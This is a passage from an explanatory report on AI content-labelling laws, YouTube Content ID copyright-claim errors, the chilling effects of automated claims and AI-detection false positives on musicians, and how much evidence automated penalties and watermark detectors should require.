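Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text to show that AI generated or altered the content. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Organisations must also label any deepfakes they publish. They must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility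 for it.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article requires disclosure that AI was involved but does not require the mark to identify a person. It places no duty on someone who wrote a song without AI.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), so it cannot create a legal duty to name users. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). This gives companies a strong reason to follow it even if they haven't signed.

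California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved its start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. The disclosure has to give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool.

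The California law does not require the disclosure to name the user, and it prohibits the detection tool from revealing personal provenance data, meaning information that someone could reasonably connect to a particular user. This safeguard is useful, but a provider could still link the unique identifier to an account in its own files. From 2027, the amendment will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find, and from 2028 it will require makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer hidden disclosures.

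China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Neither label has to name the user. But separate Chinese rules require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish, so a provider may be able to connect a content number to a person. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

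| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the mark identify a person? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force for new and older systems | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | It creates no legal duty to do so |
| California, SB 942 as amended in 2025 | In force from 2 August 2026 | No, and the public detector must not reveal personal provenance data |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | No, but separate rules require providers to verify users' identities |

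China's measures also prohibit people from maliciously forging or removing labels, which gives a victim of a copied mark some legal support. If a file has no hidden label, platforms must label it as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI when the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI. A singer whose own recording triggered the detector could therefore receive the suspected-AI label without having used AI.

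## How an automated match becomes a copyright claim

A wrong copyright claim can take away a singer's income from her song. Content ID, the YouTube system that a stranger used to claim Murphy Campbell's videos, is the largest system for making money from matches. It issued about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion through it. Content ID usually identifies the music correctly, but the company making the claim doesn't always hold the rights it asserts.

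### From reference file to revenue

Suppose the 1990s song plays in the background of a wedding video, and the song's publisher has access to Content ID. YouTube's help pages, including *How Content ID works*, describe how a match becomes a claim.

1. The publisher gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of the song. It declares which rights it owns and in which countries, and it chooses what should happen to matching videos.
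2. When the couple upload their video, Content ID compares its fingerprint with those of the reference files.
3. If part of the video matches, Content ID places a claim on it in the publisher's name.
4. Content ID applies the publisher's choice. It can block the video, track its viewing figures, or run advertisements and send the revenue to the publisher, which sometimes shares it with the uploader. The choice can differ from country to country.

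YouTube's *What is a claim?* defines a claim as an assertion of copyright ownership. An automated match can therefore lead a rights holder to assert ownership of something in a video that none of its staff have watched. Rights holders can also make claims by hand, but YouTube reports that manual claims made up only 0.37% of the total in the second half of 2023.

Content ID can also detect cover versions. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes a patent by Google employees in which the software looks first for the same recording and, if it finds none, compares melodies. One video can receive several claims, for example from a label that owns the recording and a publisher that owns the composition.

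In 2025 rights holders chose to take advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims. But YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* explains that the platform blocks any Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes with an active claim, even if the claimant's preset choice was to take the revenue or only to collect viewing figures.

In a removal request, a copyright owner asks YouTube to take a video down. A valid request puts a strike on the uploader's channel, but a claim does not. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the musician Samantha Shokin received a strike in October 2026, so her case was probably a removal request. Media Nov Records, which sells a tool that files takedowns automatically, had told YouTube that it owned her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. The recording was five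 years old and the company was one year old, so comparing the dates would have given YouTube a reason to ask for proof. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media.

### Who can make claims

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over users' uploads. To get access, a company must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people often upload. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access and 4,454 of them used it. Those 4,454 accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the platform, averaging about 562,000 claims each. At that volume, few claimants could check their claims individually.

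Everyone else has weaker tools. Anyone with an account can request a removal through a web form, and 295,531 rights holders did so in 2025. Many channels can also use the Copyright Match Tool, which finds possible copies of their videos but does not let them collect revenue from those copies.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because mistakes in it spread easily. A false request through the web form affects one or a few videos, but YouTube warns that one bad reference file can affect thousands. A news channel once supplied public domain footage of a Mars rover from NASA, the US space agency, and ended up claiming other channels' videos of the same footage, including NASA's own. YouTube's reviewers also judged more than 6% of web form requests in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. That is a good reason not to give everyone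 Content ID, although the comparison probably makes the restricted tools look more reliable than they are, because reviewers are less likely to see false claims that nobody reports.

Small labels and independent musicians can use Content ID through a distributor that already has access. Campbell's claimant got access this way. The number of approved rights holders therefore understates how many people can make claims. Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar at ETH Zurich who has studied Content ID, put the distributor's usual charge at 20–30% of revenue in a talk that Tushnet (2025) recorded in *IPSC*.

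### Earlier evidence of errors

Automated copyright notices were often unreliable before Content ID reached its present scale. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from about 108 million removal requests, mostly to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material clearly didn't match the work it allegedly infringed. In 28.4%, there were questions about the request's validity, such as a possible fair use. Better matching software could prevent the mismatches but not most of the questions about validity.

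These figures concern requests to remove links, so they don't measure how often Content ID is wrong. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes a small test of Content ID that a German music professor named Kaiser ran in 2018. He had received a claim less than three minutes after uploading a video about his project to share copyright-free music. The background music was a performance first published in 1962 and in the public domain under German law. He then opened a second account, uploaded more copyright-free recordings, and quickly received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

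### An audit with 15,740 uploads

Arnórsson and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They uploaded 15,740 videos, each with a piece of music over a blank screen, and recorded every claim. The videos were private, so nobody could find them by watching YouTube. The paper, dated July 2026, is a preliminary draft and its figures may change. The main figures match those in the public abstract of an earlier version, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert's *Out of Tune?*.

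The researchers separated two measures that people often confuse. Matching accuracy is how often a claim names the work in the video, while enforcement accuracy is how closely the claims agree with existing rights. A claim on a Bach recording can name the right suite and still be invalid, because Bach died in 1750 and nobody owns the composition.

To measure both, the team used 4,000 thirty-second clips of commercial recordings from Spotify and 790 classical recordings that anyone may reuse. The classical set included concerts from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, piano pieces that Bernd Krueger produced with notation software, and Bach played by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka. The compositions are in the public domain, and the performers released the recordings under Creative Commons licences. Some of these recordings are still in copyright, but YouTube's rules exclude them from Content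 ID because no claimant has exclusive rights to them.

| | Commercial recordings | Free classical recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 4,000 | 790 |
| Videos open to a valid claim | All | None |
| Videos that received a claim | 2,186 (54.7%) | 359 (45.4%) |
| Claims that named the right work | 97.9% | 92.6% |

Nearly half of the videos that should have received no claim got one, and nearly half of the videos with protected recordings got none. Matching was much more accurate, with almost all claims on the commercial clips identifying the right song.

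The 92.6% for classical music is less reassuring, because it counts a match as right if the composition is right. All 417 claims on the classical videos pointed to the wrong recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's 2010 recording. Of those claims, 295 asserted rights in a recording, not a composition. Arnórsson and colleagues' conclusion that the main constraints are not technological seems truer of pop than of classical or folk music, where many performers play the same notes. A pianist who records a Bach suite would reasonably call a claim based on somebody else's performance a matching error. The researchers could see only the labels on the reference files, so they couldn't always distinguish a bad match from a correct match to a mislabelled file.

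For the commercial recordings, they also tested whether weak detection could explain the missing claims. They estimated the share of uploads that would receive a correct claim if the software never failed to detect music in its database:

adjusted rate = (share of claims naming the right work × share of uploads claimed) / detection rate

The detection rate comes from a 2007 study by Google engineers, which suggests a range from 90% to 99.7%. With the lower figure, the adjusted rate is 0.979 × 0.547 / 0.90, or about 59%. Even if the software missed one in ten of the recordings it had on file, about 40% of the protected uploads would lack a correct claim for another reason, such as a missing reference file or an owner who chose not to enforce.

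The 45.4% is also not the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong, which depends on the mix of music in the videos. Suppose a channel uses commercial recordings in 90% of its videos and free classical recordings in the other 10%. At the audit's rates, about 8% of its claimed videos would be claimed wrongly. If it used the two kinds equally, the share would be 45%. The audit gives no error rate for YouTube as a whole because nobody knows the mix there, and the classical set represents only one kind of free music.

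### Why the claims and the rights differ

YouTube says it cannot determine who holds a copyright. It has a team that looks for suspicious reference files, and it removes a file if the partner ignores a request to review it. It also advises partners to exclude material they don't own and to have a person review doubtful matches, but partners decide how far to use these options. A television company that supplies a whole talk show as a reference file may end up claiming a film-maker's own trailer because a guest on the show played a clip of it.

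Some claimants may be acting dishonestly. LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the classical videos, about twice as many as the next most frequent claimant. Arnórsson and colleagues found that it and its affiliates based their claims on wrong information about composers, such as crediting Bartók with a piece by Haydn. They consider this consistent with copyfraud, meaning false claims of copyright over works that nobody owns. The 2025 abstract said "copyright trolls" drove the wrong claims, but the later figures don't support putting most of the blame on this one entity, since banning it would have removed less than a fifth of the claims.

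YouTube doesn't require claimants to enter the date on which a copyright ends. When a work enters the public domain, the claimant is supposed to update the entry, but it has little reason to do so quickly while it still earns money from the claims. If it doesn't, the error lasts until an uploader challenges it, and uploaders disputed only 0.51% of claims in 2025.

Copyright terms differ between countries. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is in the public domain in the United States, while his Fifth, published in 1939, is still in copyright there. Both remain in copyright in the European Union until 2045, so a claim on the First should apply in the EU but not in the United States. The researchers looked at 630 compositions by 22 composers, all in copyright in the EU. Among claims on works that were out of copyright in the United States, 49% applied there anyway, compared with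 62% for works still in copyright there. In his 2025 talk, Bechtold had given a figure of 60% for the wrong claims, which shows how much the preliminary numbers can change.

When the team compared works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between 6 and 10 percentage points. Claimants seem to choose countries for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each work. The researchers had to determine the works' US status using publication dates, notes in a public archive of scores, and GPT-5, so they probably misclassified a few, but the three methods gave broadly similar results.

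Content ID, to which access is restricted, claimed about 90% of the clips from the three major record companies and about 50% of those from other labels. Among independent labels' clips, those of the most popular recordings were 67 percentage points more likely to be claimed than those of the least popular, compared with about 25 points for major labels' clips. The major companies seem to register nearly everything, while smaller labels' less popular recordings are often missing from the database.

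Exclusion may not explain the whole gap. Some small labels could join through a distributor but decide that the likely revenue isn't worth the fee. Tushnet suggested at the 2025 talk that some of the unclaimed tracks might belong to Spotify, which would have little interest in claiming them on YouTube.

Musicians whose recordings are missing from the database are more vulnerable to false claims, as Campbell seems to have been. Opening Content ID to everyone would let her register her recordings, but it would also let in more people like her claimant. Arnórsson and colleagues argue that a platform pursuing its own interests will typically restrict access and spend too little on the accuracy of its data. This is plausible because most wrong claims redirect an uploader's revenue and probably cost YouTube little.

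### What influence and style scores would add

A system that charged people based on influence or style scores would need the same kind of ownership data as Content ID. If somebody had registered Campbell's recording of "Darling Corey" as his own, the system would pay him instead of her, even if its influence scores were perfectly accurate.

Errors in the scores would add to errors in the ownership data. Suppose 90% of the ownership entries in a database are correct, and errors in ownership and matching are independent. With the 97.9% matching accuracy that the audit found for commercial recordings, about 88% of claims would name both the right work and the right owner. With the 35% precision that Sindlinger and colleagues found for the best influence method at tracing facts, about 32% would. Cleaning up the ownership data would therefore do little for a method that often picks the wrong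 work, though the 32% figure isn't a forecast for music.

An uploader would also find it harder to challenge an influence score than a Content ID match, because the score doesn't identify a passage she can check. With Content ID, she can listen to the matched passage and compare it with the recording it supposedly came from.

Smaller schemes may avoid part of the ownership problem. STIM, for example, currently licenses only works whose rights holders it has consulted individually. Individual consultation would be much harder for a catalogue the size of YouTube's.

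YouTube is extending automated detection beyond exact copies. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 4 December 2026) announced a tool that scans for AI-generated imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The artist then decides whether to request removal, which is safer than a preset choice because somebody can listen first. A human singer who sounds like a participating artist would be at risk only if the software mistook her recording for AI and the artist didn't notice.

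According to the same announcement, YouTube would stop paying subscription revenue for fully AI-generated tracks. If YouTube misclassified a human singer's recording as fully AI-generated, she would lose that income even though nobody had claimed her song.

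## How automated claims change what creators make

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful expression because they fear a penalty. For example, a musician who expects a false claim or a wrong AI label might drop old folk tunes from her channel, avoid a style that seems to set off detectors, or stop posting. Someone who stops uploading whole films after a takedown notice is obeying copyright law, so that is not a chilling effect.

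### Work that leaves no record

To demonstrate a chilling effect, a researcher needs evidence that people published less than they otherwise would have, that the missing work was lawful, and that fear of a penalty was the reason. This is hard to establish because work that nobody made leaves no record. Suppose a singer records ten public domain songs but posts only eight because a stranger once claimed two of her videos. The platform's records show eight videos and no claims. Its error rate may even seem to improve, because she never posted the two songs most likely to attract a wrong claim.

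The best evidence would come from sending takedown notices to creators at random and comparing what recipients and non-recipients made afterward. Threatening innocent people for research would be unethical, so studies rely on weaker designs. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, acknowledges in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* that people have doubted the evidence for chilling effects for as long as the idea has existed. Large studies are scarce in other fields too. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), which compares tweets from before and after Hong Kong's national security law, notes that self-censorship has been studied quantitatively far less than outright blocking.

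Casey Fiesler's team at Georgia Tech collected 100,000 public forum posts, according to infoDOCKET's *Georgia Tech Research Finds Copyright Confusion Has Chilling Effects* (2014). Some people wrote that they had decided not to upload work to YouTube after improper takedown notices. Others had heard from fellow users that their work would definitely infringe without the copyright holder's permission. The posts are good evidence that chilling effects happen, but they don't show how common these effects are, because most people who drop a project probably don't announce it.

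### Posting less after a takedown notice

In the strongest of the copyright studies, *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) observed what people did instead of asking them. They followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received an automated takedown notice from a copyright enforcement bot. Penney, who also worked on the study, told Lumen, a database of takedown requests, that the notices dated from January and February 2020.

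The researchers used an interrupted time series, measuring the trend in each account's posting before the notice and checking whether the level or the trend changed afterwards. Across 5.17 million tweets, accounts sent fewer tweets after the notice, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising on average, began to fall. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) gives the drop in tweets as 3.2%.

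This method compares accounts with their own past, so something other than the notice could explain part of the change. Suppose a music fan usually tweets ten times a day but doubles that during a festival, and one of the extra tweets gets a notice. When the festival ends, she goes back to ten. Her record shows a rise, a notice and a fall, even if the notice didn't bother her. The researchers found a rise before the notices, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The pandemic, which began to change how people used social media within weeks of the notices, could also have raised or lowered the numbers.

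A comparison group would help show whether copyright notices change what creators make. A study could compare accounts that received notices with equally busy accounts that didn't. Magesan, Morales and Muço used a similar approach in *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, their study of a 2020 Turkish law that put pressure on social media companies. They compared people who had publicly criticised the law with groups it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities.

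Matias and colleagues also counted tweets without analysing what was in them. The missing 3.2% could have been pirated football clips, in which case the notices worked as intended, or jokes and opinions, in which case they chilled lawful speech. The study measured only people who received a notice, so it would miss anyone who became more cautious after hearing about a friend's. The findings may also not apply to songs, because a musician who has spent months on an album may be more determined to release it than someone who wrote a tweet in seconds, or may have more to lose.

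### What people say they would do

Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, surveyed a nationally representative sample, asking 1,296 people to imagine that they or a friend had received a notice that a platform had removed something they posted. He also examined 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had been the targets of takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that sets the procedure for such requests.

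Many respondents said they would become more cautious about much more than the removed item. According to the Stanford review, 75% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, 72% would be less likely to share things they had made themselves, and 59% would be less likely to keep using search engines as before. Only 34% would challenge a removal they thought was mistaken. Women were less willing to do so, and Penney concludes that notices probably affect women and poorer people more. He also found that telling people about their legal rights could reduce the effect.

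The 72% and the 3.2% fall in tweets can both be true, because Penney counted people who expected to hold back at all, while the Twitter study measured how much less people posted. For example, if three-quarters of the accounts had each cut their tweets by 4% and the rest had changed nothing, the average fall would have been 3%.

People are also poor at predicting how they would react to a hypothetical letter. A French government survey, summarised in the Stanford review, asked people about real experiences. Of those who had had an upload blocked, 58% had challenged the most recent decision, whereas 34% of Penney's respondents said they would. The two surveys covered different countries and different kinds of removal, so the gap may not be entirely due to people being more willing to challenge removals than they predict. On YouTube, by contrast, uploaders dispute very few Content ID claims,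 though many of them presumably know that the claim is correct.

One reason to take the answers Penney collected seriously is that people don't say they fear every law. Citron and Penney's *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019) studied nearly 1,300 American adults' reactions to a law against online harassment. The expected chilling effect was negligible, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*.

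### Why fan creators don't fight back

*Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) draws on a 2017 survey of 2,376 fans, many of whom write stories or make videos based on existing films, books and games. The Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit that supports fan works, distributed the survey through social media and mailing lists. The researchers counted the answers about takedowns and sorted the written comments into themes. About 75% of respondents were unfamiliar with the DMCA, and even those who knew of it couldn't describe it accurately.

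Some respondents were afraid of the rules. Contesting a takedown under the DMCA means declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, which is daunting for someone who isn't sure what fair use covers. Others found the procedure confusing or didn't want to give their real names, a particular problem for fans who publish under pseudonyms. A third group understood the procedure and would have used it, but thought they had no chance against a large company or an automated decision.

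These comments mainly explain why people don't contest a removal, not why they don't make the work. Some respondents said they had held back other videos, but the survey can't show how much work the public missed or whether that work was lawful. Fans who answer a survey from an organisation that defends fan works may also have stronger views about takedowns than other fans. The study is an unfinished draft, and its data predate the recent growth in AI detection.

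### Music that changes before anyone hears it

Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed 14 artists from EU countries between May and July 2022 for *We Learn Through Mistakes*. Most were painters, illustrators, photographers or other visual artists who used social media to promote their work. Nine had experienced a copyright takedown or knew someone who had. Most described censoring themselves, avoiding certain kinds of post or changing their work before publishing it.

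A Bulgarian artist said she deleted or distorted the sound in videos of her shows because music was playing in the room. A Greek artist didn't make Reels, Instagram's short videos, because working out which music was safe on which platform felt like guessing. A Romanian artist asked her boyfriend, a composer, to write music for her posts, and said few people have that option. Several artists used only songs Instagram had already cleared. These artists still published, so counting posts, as the Twitter study did, would have missed most of the effect.

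It is less clear how much of this caution concerned lawful work. Using a hit song in a promotional video without a licence usually infringes copyright. Posting a close replica of another artist's painting may infringe it too, and the Bulgarian artist also altered such replicas before posting them. The Portuguese illustrator's colleague could provide a better example of a chilling effect. He designed a poster for a rock band, but lost a video of its launch because the band's music was playing. If he left the sound out next time, he would be giving up something that the band would probably have allowed.

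Interviews with fourteen volunteers can't show how common self-censorship is among European artists. The volunteers had agreed to an interview after an earlier survey about artists and digital technology, so they may have had more to say about platforms than most artists. The interviews took place while EU countries were adopting Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which makes platforms more responsible for what users upload. Dergacheva and Katzenbach suspect that the law increased moderation, but most interviewees didn't think copyright moderation had increased in the previous year.

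### What creators complain about

YouTubers also post videos about their copyright problems. For *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, Blake Hallinan, CJ Reynolds and Omer Rothenstein searched for English-language complaints of this kind from 2019 onwards. Two of the researchers recorded what the YouTuber in each video blamed and suggested doing. They stopped at 135 videos, when the findings had become repetitive.

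| Response that the video discussed | Videos out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Appeal | 74 |
| Go public | 68 |
| Self-censor | 17 |
| Edit the video | 13 |
| Remove the video | 9 |

Self-censorship came up in about one in eight videos. The share of all creators who censor themselves may differ, because the sample includes only people who were willing to complain in public. It excludes anyone who gave up on YouTube or became too cautious to attract attention. Men made at least 101 of the videos and women made 13.

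The complaints are more useful as evidence of what creators fear. Of the 135 videos, 67 criticised claims filed by hand and only 34 criticised automated ones, although automated claims are far more common. Copyright strikes, which can lead to a creator losing the whole channel, were mentioned in 106. Creators seem to worry more about a malicious rival than about the software, and more about losing a channel than the revenue from one video.

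*Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021), an earlier study of the same kind, found similar frustration. It analysed 144 videos from 2017 to 2019, many of which offered tips for avoiding claims. Of the 83 that expressed a feeling about YouTube's enforcement, 75 were negative. The sample has the same weakness, since satisfied creators have little reason to make a video about copyright.

### From takedowns to influence scores

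All of these copyright studies concern takedown notices, content matching or platform moderation, and most of the people in them were reusing existing material. None measured how influence scores or watermarks affect what creators make.

The effects could depend on the type of claim. A person whose video contains a claimed song can remove the song, but the writer of an original ballad with a high influence score has no passage to remove, so she could lower the score only by guessing which parts of her style caused it. People who have used AI for editing or translation are the most exposed to claims based on watermarks. They might stop using the software, which would matter most to people writing in a second language.

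AI detectors are more comparable to influence scores because they also judge original work from statistical patterns. The evidence about them here consists of individual cases.

### Human music labelled as AI-generated

Papa Michigan, a veteran Jamaican dancehall singer, planned to release the album *So Many Roads* in 2026. TuneCore, which delivers recordings to streaming services, wrote that its review team had found signs of generative AI in the seventh track, "Who Can Be Against Me". This made the entire album ineligible for distribution. Michigan posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. He also appealed, calling the song "a 100-per-cent human studio recording" and asking for a human moderator. He then took the song off the album and released the rest on 14 August, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026).

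In April 2026, TuneCore accused the band Zao of using generative AI, and the band couldn't get a person there to explain why, as VICE reported. Zao responded by publishing its recording session. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) describes the session's drifting timing, audible breaths and a warning that one track was too loud. "If we were using AI," the band wrote, "it did its job poorly." TuneCore reversed its decision after the public complaints, and the band announced that its four-song EP, *Pillars*, would come out on 26 June. The reason for the flag remained unclear, according to Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026). Zao had used TuneCore for more than a decade and had fans who would complain, advantages that a new musician would not have.

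In both cases the musicians supplied the evidence of human authorship, but studio footage and a full recording session are fairly strong evidence. Neither case is in itself a chilling effect, because the distributor, not the musicians, held the music back. There would be a chilling effect if musicians started recording differently to avoid being flagged.

Some have already been advised to do so. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the newspaper that rejections of human-made music were becoming more common. He suggested that producers keep video and raw recordings as proof, and check whether their drums are perfectly in time and their vocals heavily Auto-Tuned, because detectors can mistake either for AI. Keeping recordings is sensible, but checking for these features may lead musicians to change lawful artistic choices to avoid being flagged. It also wouldn't have helped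 Zao, whose timing was already loose.

Electronic musicians would have to change their music the most to avoid being flagged. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, summarises reporting that electronic music attracts the most false flags, including on synthesiser tracks from the 1980s, which predate today's AI music software. Drum machines and altered vocals seem to trigger the detection tools. The detectors estimate the likelihood that AI was involved but can't establish how a song was made. King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warns that platforms can nevertheless treat these estimates as verdicts.

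Distributors have reasons to be strict about AI music. Mullings says that streaming services are pressing them to identify it before it reaches listeners, and that Universal Music Group is suing the distributor DistroKid over thousands of unlabelled AI tracks. Missing an AI track could therefore get a distributor sued, whereas wrongly rejecting a track mostly hurts the musician.

Detection also protects musicians' pay. Deezer (2026) says that it flagged more than 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and that up to 85% of the streams on them were fraudulent. It excluded those streams from its royalty calculations, so they didn't reduce human artists' share. The figures come from a company that sells its detector, but the fraud is a real problem. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them available, so a wrong flag would do less damage than a rejected album, though it could still hurt a musician's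 reputation.

### Claims that allow reuse

Content ID may also encourage creativity by making reuse easier. Rights holders usually take the advertising revenue from a claimed video, and the video normally stays online. A couple who use a 1990s song in their wedding video would probably never negotiate a licence, and without Content ID the publisher might ask YouTube to remove the video. Content ID lets the couple share it while the publisher gets paid.

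Kaye and Gray describe a similar arrangement for videos of people playing and discussing video games. A 2020 study they cite found that copyright claims seldom led to the removal of these videos, although a game's owner could still take the revenue. The videos advertise the games, so many publishers tolerate them.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that matching software will eliminate remixes and fan videos. It is less reassuring for a musician who lives on her advertising income, and it doesn't help someone who made the whole recording herself, because she didn't need a licence and a claim only takes her money.

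Too little protection can also discourage creators. The artists whom Dergacheva and Katzenbach interviewed complained about both stolen work and blocked videos. A Greek painter said that he couldn't check every platform for copies of his pictures, and a Croatian tattoo artist had accepted that anything she posted might be stolen. A Romanian artist said of platforms' copyright rules that "when it should work, it doesn't and when it shouldn't work, it does". Some of the YouTubers in the callout videos were unwilling to file strikes even against people who had re-uploaded their videos unedited, because other creators disapprove of strikes.

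An artist who keeps her best paintings offline because she expects people to copy them leaves as little record as one who does so for fear of a false claim. Researchers may also have looked harder for the effects of false claims than for those of copying. The Stanford review notes that many studies of wrongful removals came from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and it expresses hope for more data from rights holders and others harmed by online content.

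## How much proof an automated accusation should need

TuneCore rejected recordings by Papa Michigan and Zao, and the musicians then had to show that people had made them. Whether that order is fair depends on how likely such an accusation is to be right and how much harm a wrong one does. A score may be high enough to justify labelling a recording as AI-generated but too weak to justify a penalty.

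### How coincidence weakens a match

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 new songs, and 100 of them copy earlier songs. Its software finds a match for 99 of those 100. It also finds matches for some songs whose writers copied nobody, because two people can independently write the same tune.

| | 1% of independent songs match | 10% of independent songs match |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that match | 99 | 99 |
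| Independent songs that match | 99 | 990 |
| Chance that a matched song is a copy | 50% | 9% |

The software catches the same 99 copies in both cases. But if 10% of independent songs match, as could happen in a genre where many songs share a pattern, ten out of eleven matches are coincidences.

A low overall false-match rate can hide this problem. Suppose blues makes up 5% of uploads, and 10% of independent blues songs match but only 0.5% of other independent songs do. The overall rate is then about 1%. The platform could accurately report that rate even though a blues musician's match had only a 9% chance of being correct.

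A 9% chance is still nine times the chance before the match. It may justify asking a person to listen to both songs, but not removing one of them.

### Setting the threshold by the penalty

Let p be the chance that a matched song is a copy, and let c be how many times worse it is to penalise an independent songwriter than to let a copier go. The average harm from a penalty is (1 − p) × c, and the average harm from doing nothing is p. A penalty therefore does less harm only if:

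p > c / (1 + c)

The table applies this to the same platform, using illustrative values of c. The last column gives the highest share of independent songs that can match before the penalty does more harm than good.

| Action | c | Chance of copying needed | Independent songs that may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a label that is easy to correct | 1 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| Withhold the song's income | 9 | 90% | 1 in 900 |
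| Remove the song and penalise the account | 99 | 99% | 1 in 9,900 |

A publisher and a songwriter would probably disagree about how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed copy. But a platform that removes songs when half its matches are wrong treats a wrongful removal as no worse, and it should have to defend that choice.

American civil courts also decide most questions by asking what is more likely than not, which corresponds to a c of 1. But they decide after hearing both sides, while an automated system usually acts before the songwriter has said anything. That is a good reason to require a higher score before it acts.

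### Detectors that can answer "inconclusive"

*Watermarking*, the October 2026 paper that recommends comparing a disputed text with texts of known origin, also proposes letting a detector return no verdict. The provider collects one set of texts with its watermark and one without. It treats a score as unusually high if at most 1% of unmarked texts would score that high, and as unusually low if at most 10% of marked texts would score that low.

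| Compared with unmarked texts | Compared with marked texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually high | Normal | Watermark supported |
| Normal | Unusually low | Watermark not supported |
| Normal | Normal | Inconclusive |
| Unusually high | Unusually low | Inconclusive, and the provider should investigate |

Suppose each set contains 999 texts. If 40 unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed one and 150 marked texts score no higher than it, the two shares are about 4% and 15%. Neither is below its limit, so the result is inconclusive. The limit for false attribution is stricter because wrongly saying a text has a watermark usually does more harm than missing one.

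The paper tests this by simulating a simple tournament watermark. As the simulated editor replaced up to 40% of the words in marked texts of about 1,600 tokens, "supported" results fell from 88% to 3% and inconclusive results rose from 12% to 88%. The detector wrongly attributed at most 1.7% of unmarked texts. A detector should fail this way, with weaker evidence leading to more inconclusive results rather than more accusations.

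A "supported" result still doesn't have a 99% chance of being right. The detector supported only 24% of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens after a tenth of their words were replaced. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 texts were watermarked, the detector would correctly support 24 and could wrongly support up to 99. The paper therefore says a report should never present the score as the probability that AI wrote the text.

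The error limits rest on a mathematical proof, but they hold only under certain conditions:

- The disputed text must be like the comparison texts in language, subject, length and amount of editing, and the provider must use the same model version and key.
- The provider must know from its own records which comparison texts have the watermark, rather than relying on another detector.
- It must fix the scoring method and choose the comparison group before it sees the disputed text's score.
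- It needs at least 99 unmarked texts to support a 1% limit.
- Anyone who tests many texts, or repeatedly tests revised versions of one text, must correct for the extra chances of a false result.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. When the simulation compared texts that had lost 15% of their original words with unedited ones, the detector wrongly reported "not supported" for between 80% and nearly 100% of marked texts. That error favours people who used AI. Comparing computer code with essays could instead lead to false accusations against programmers who didn't use AI.

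Even when the conditions are met, the limits hold on average over many possible comparison sets, so one provider's actual rate may be somewhat higher. The simulation also used artificial word probabilities and random replacements, not real prose, paraphrase or translation. It is still unclear whether a provider could meet the conditions for texts that people find online.

### Safeguards for similarity and influence scores

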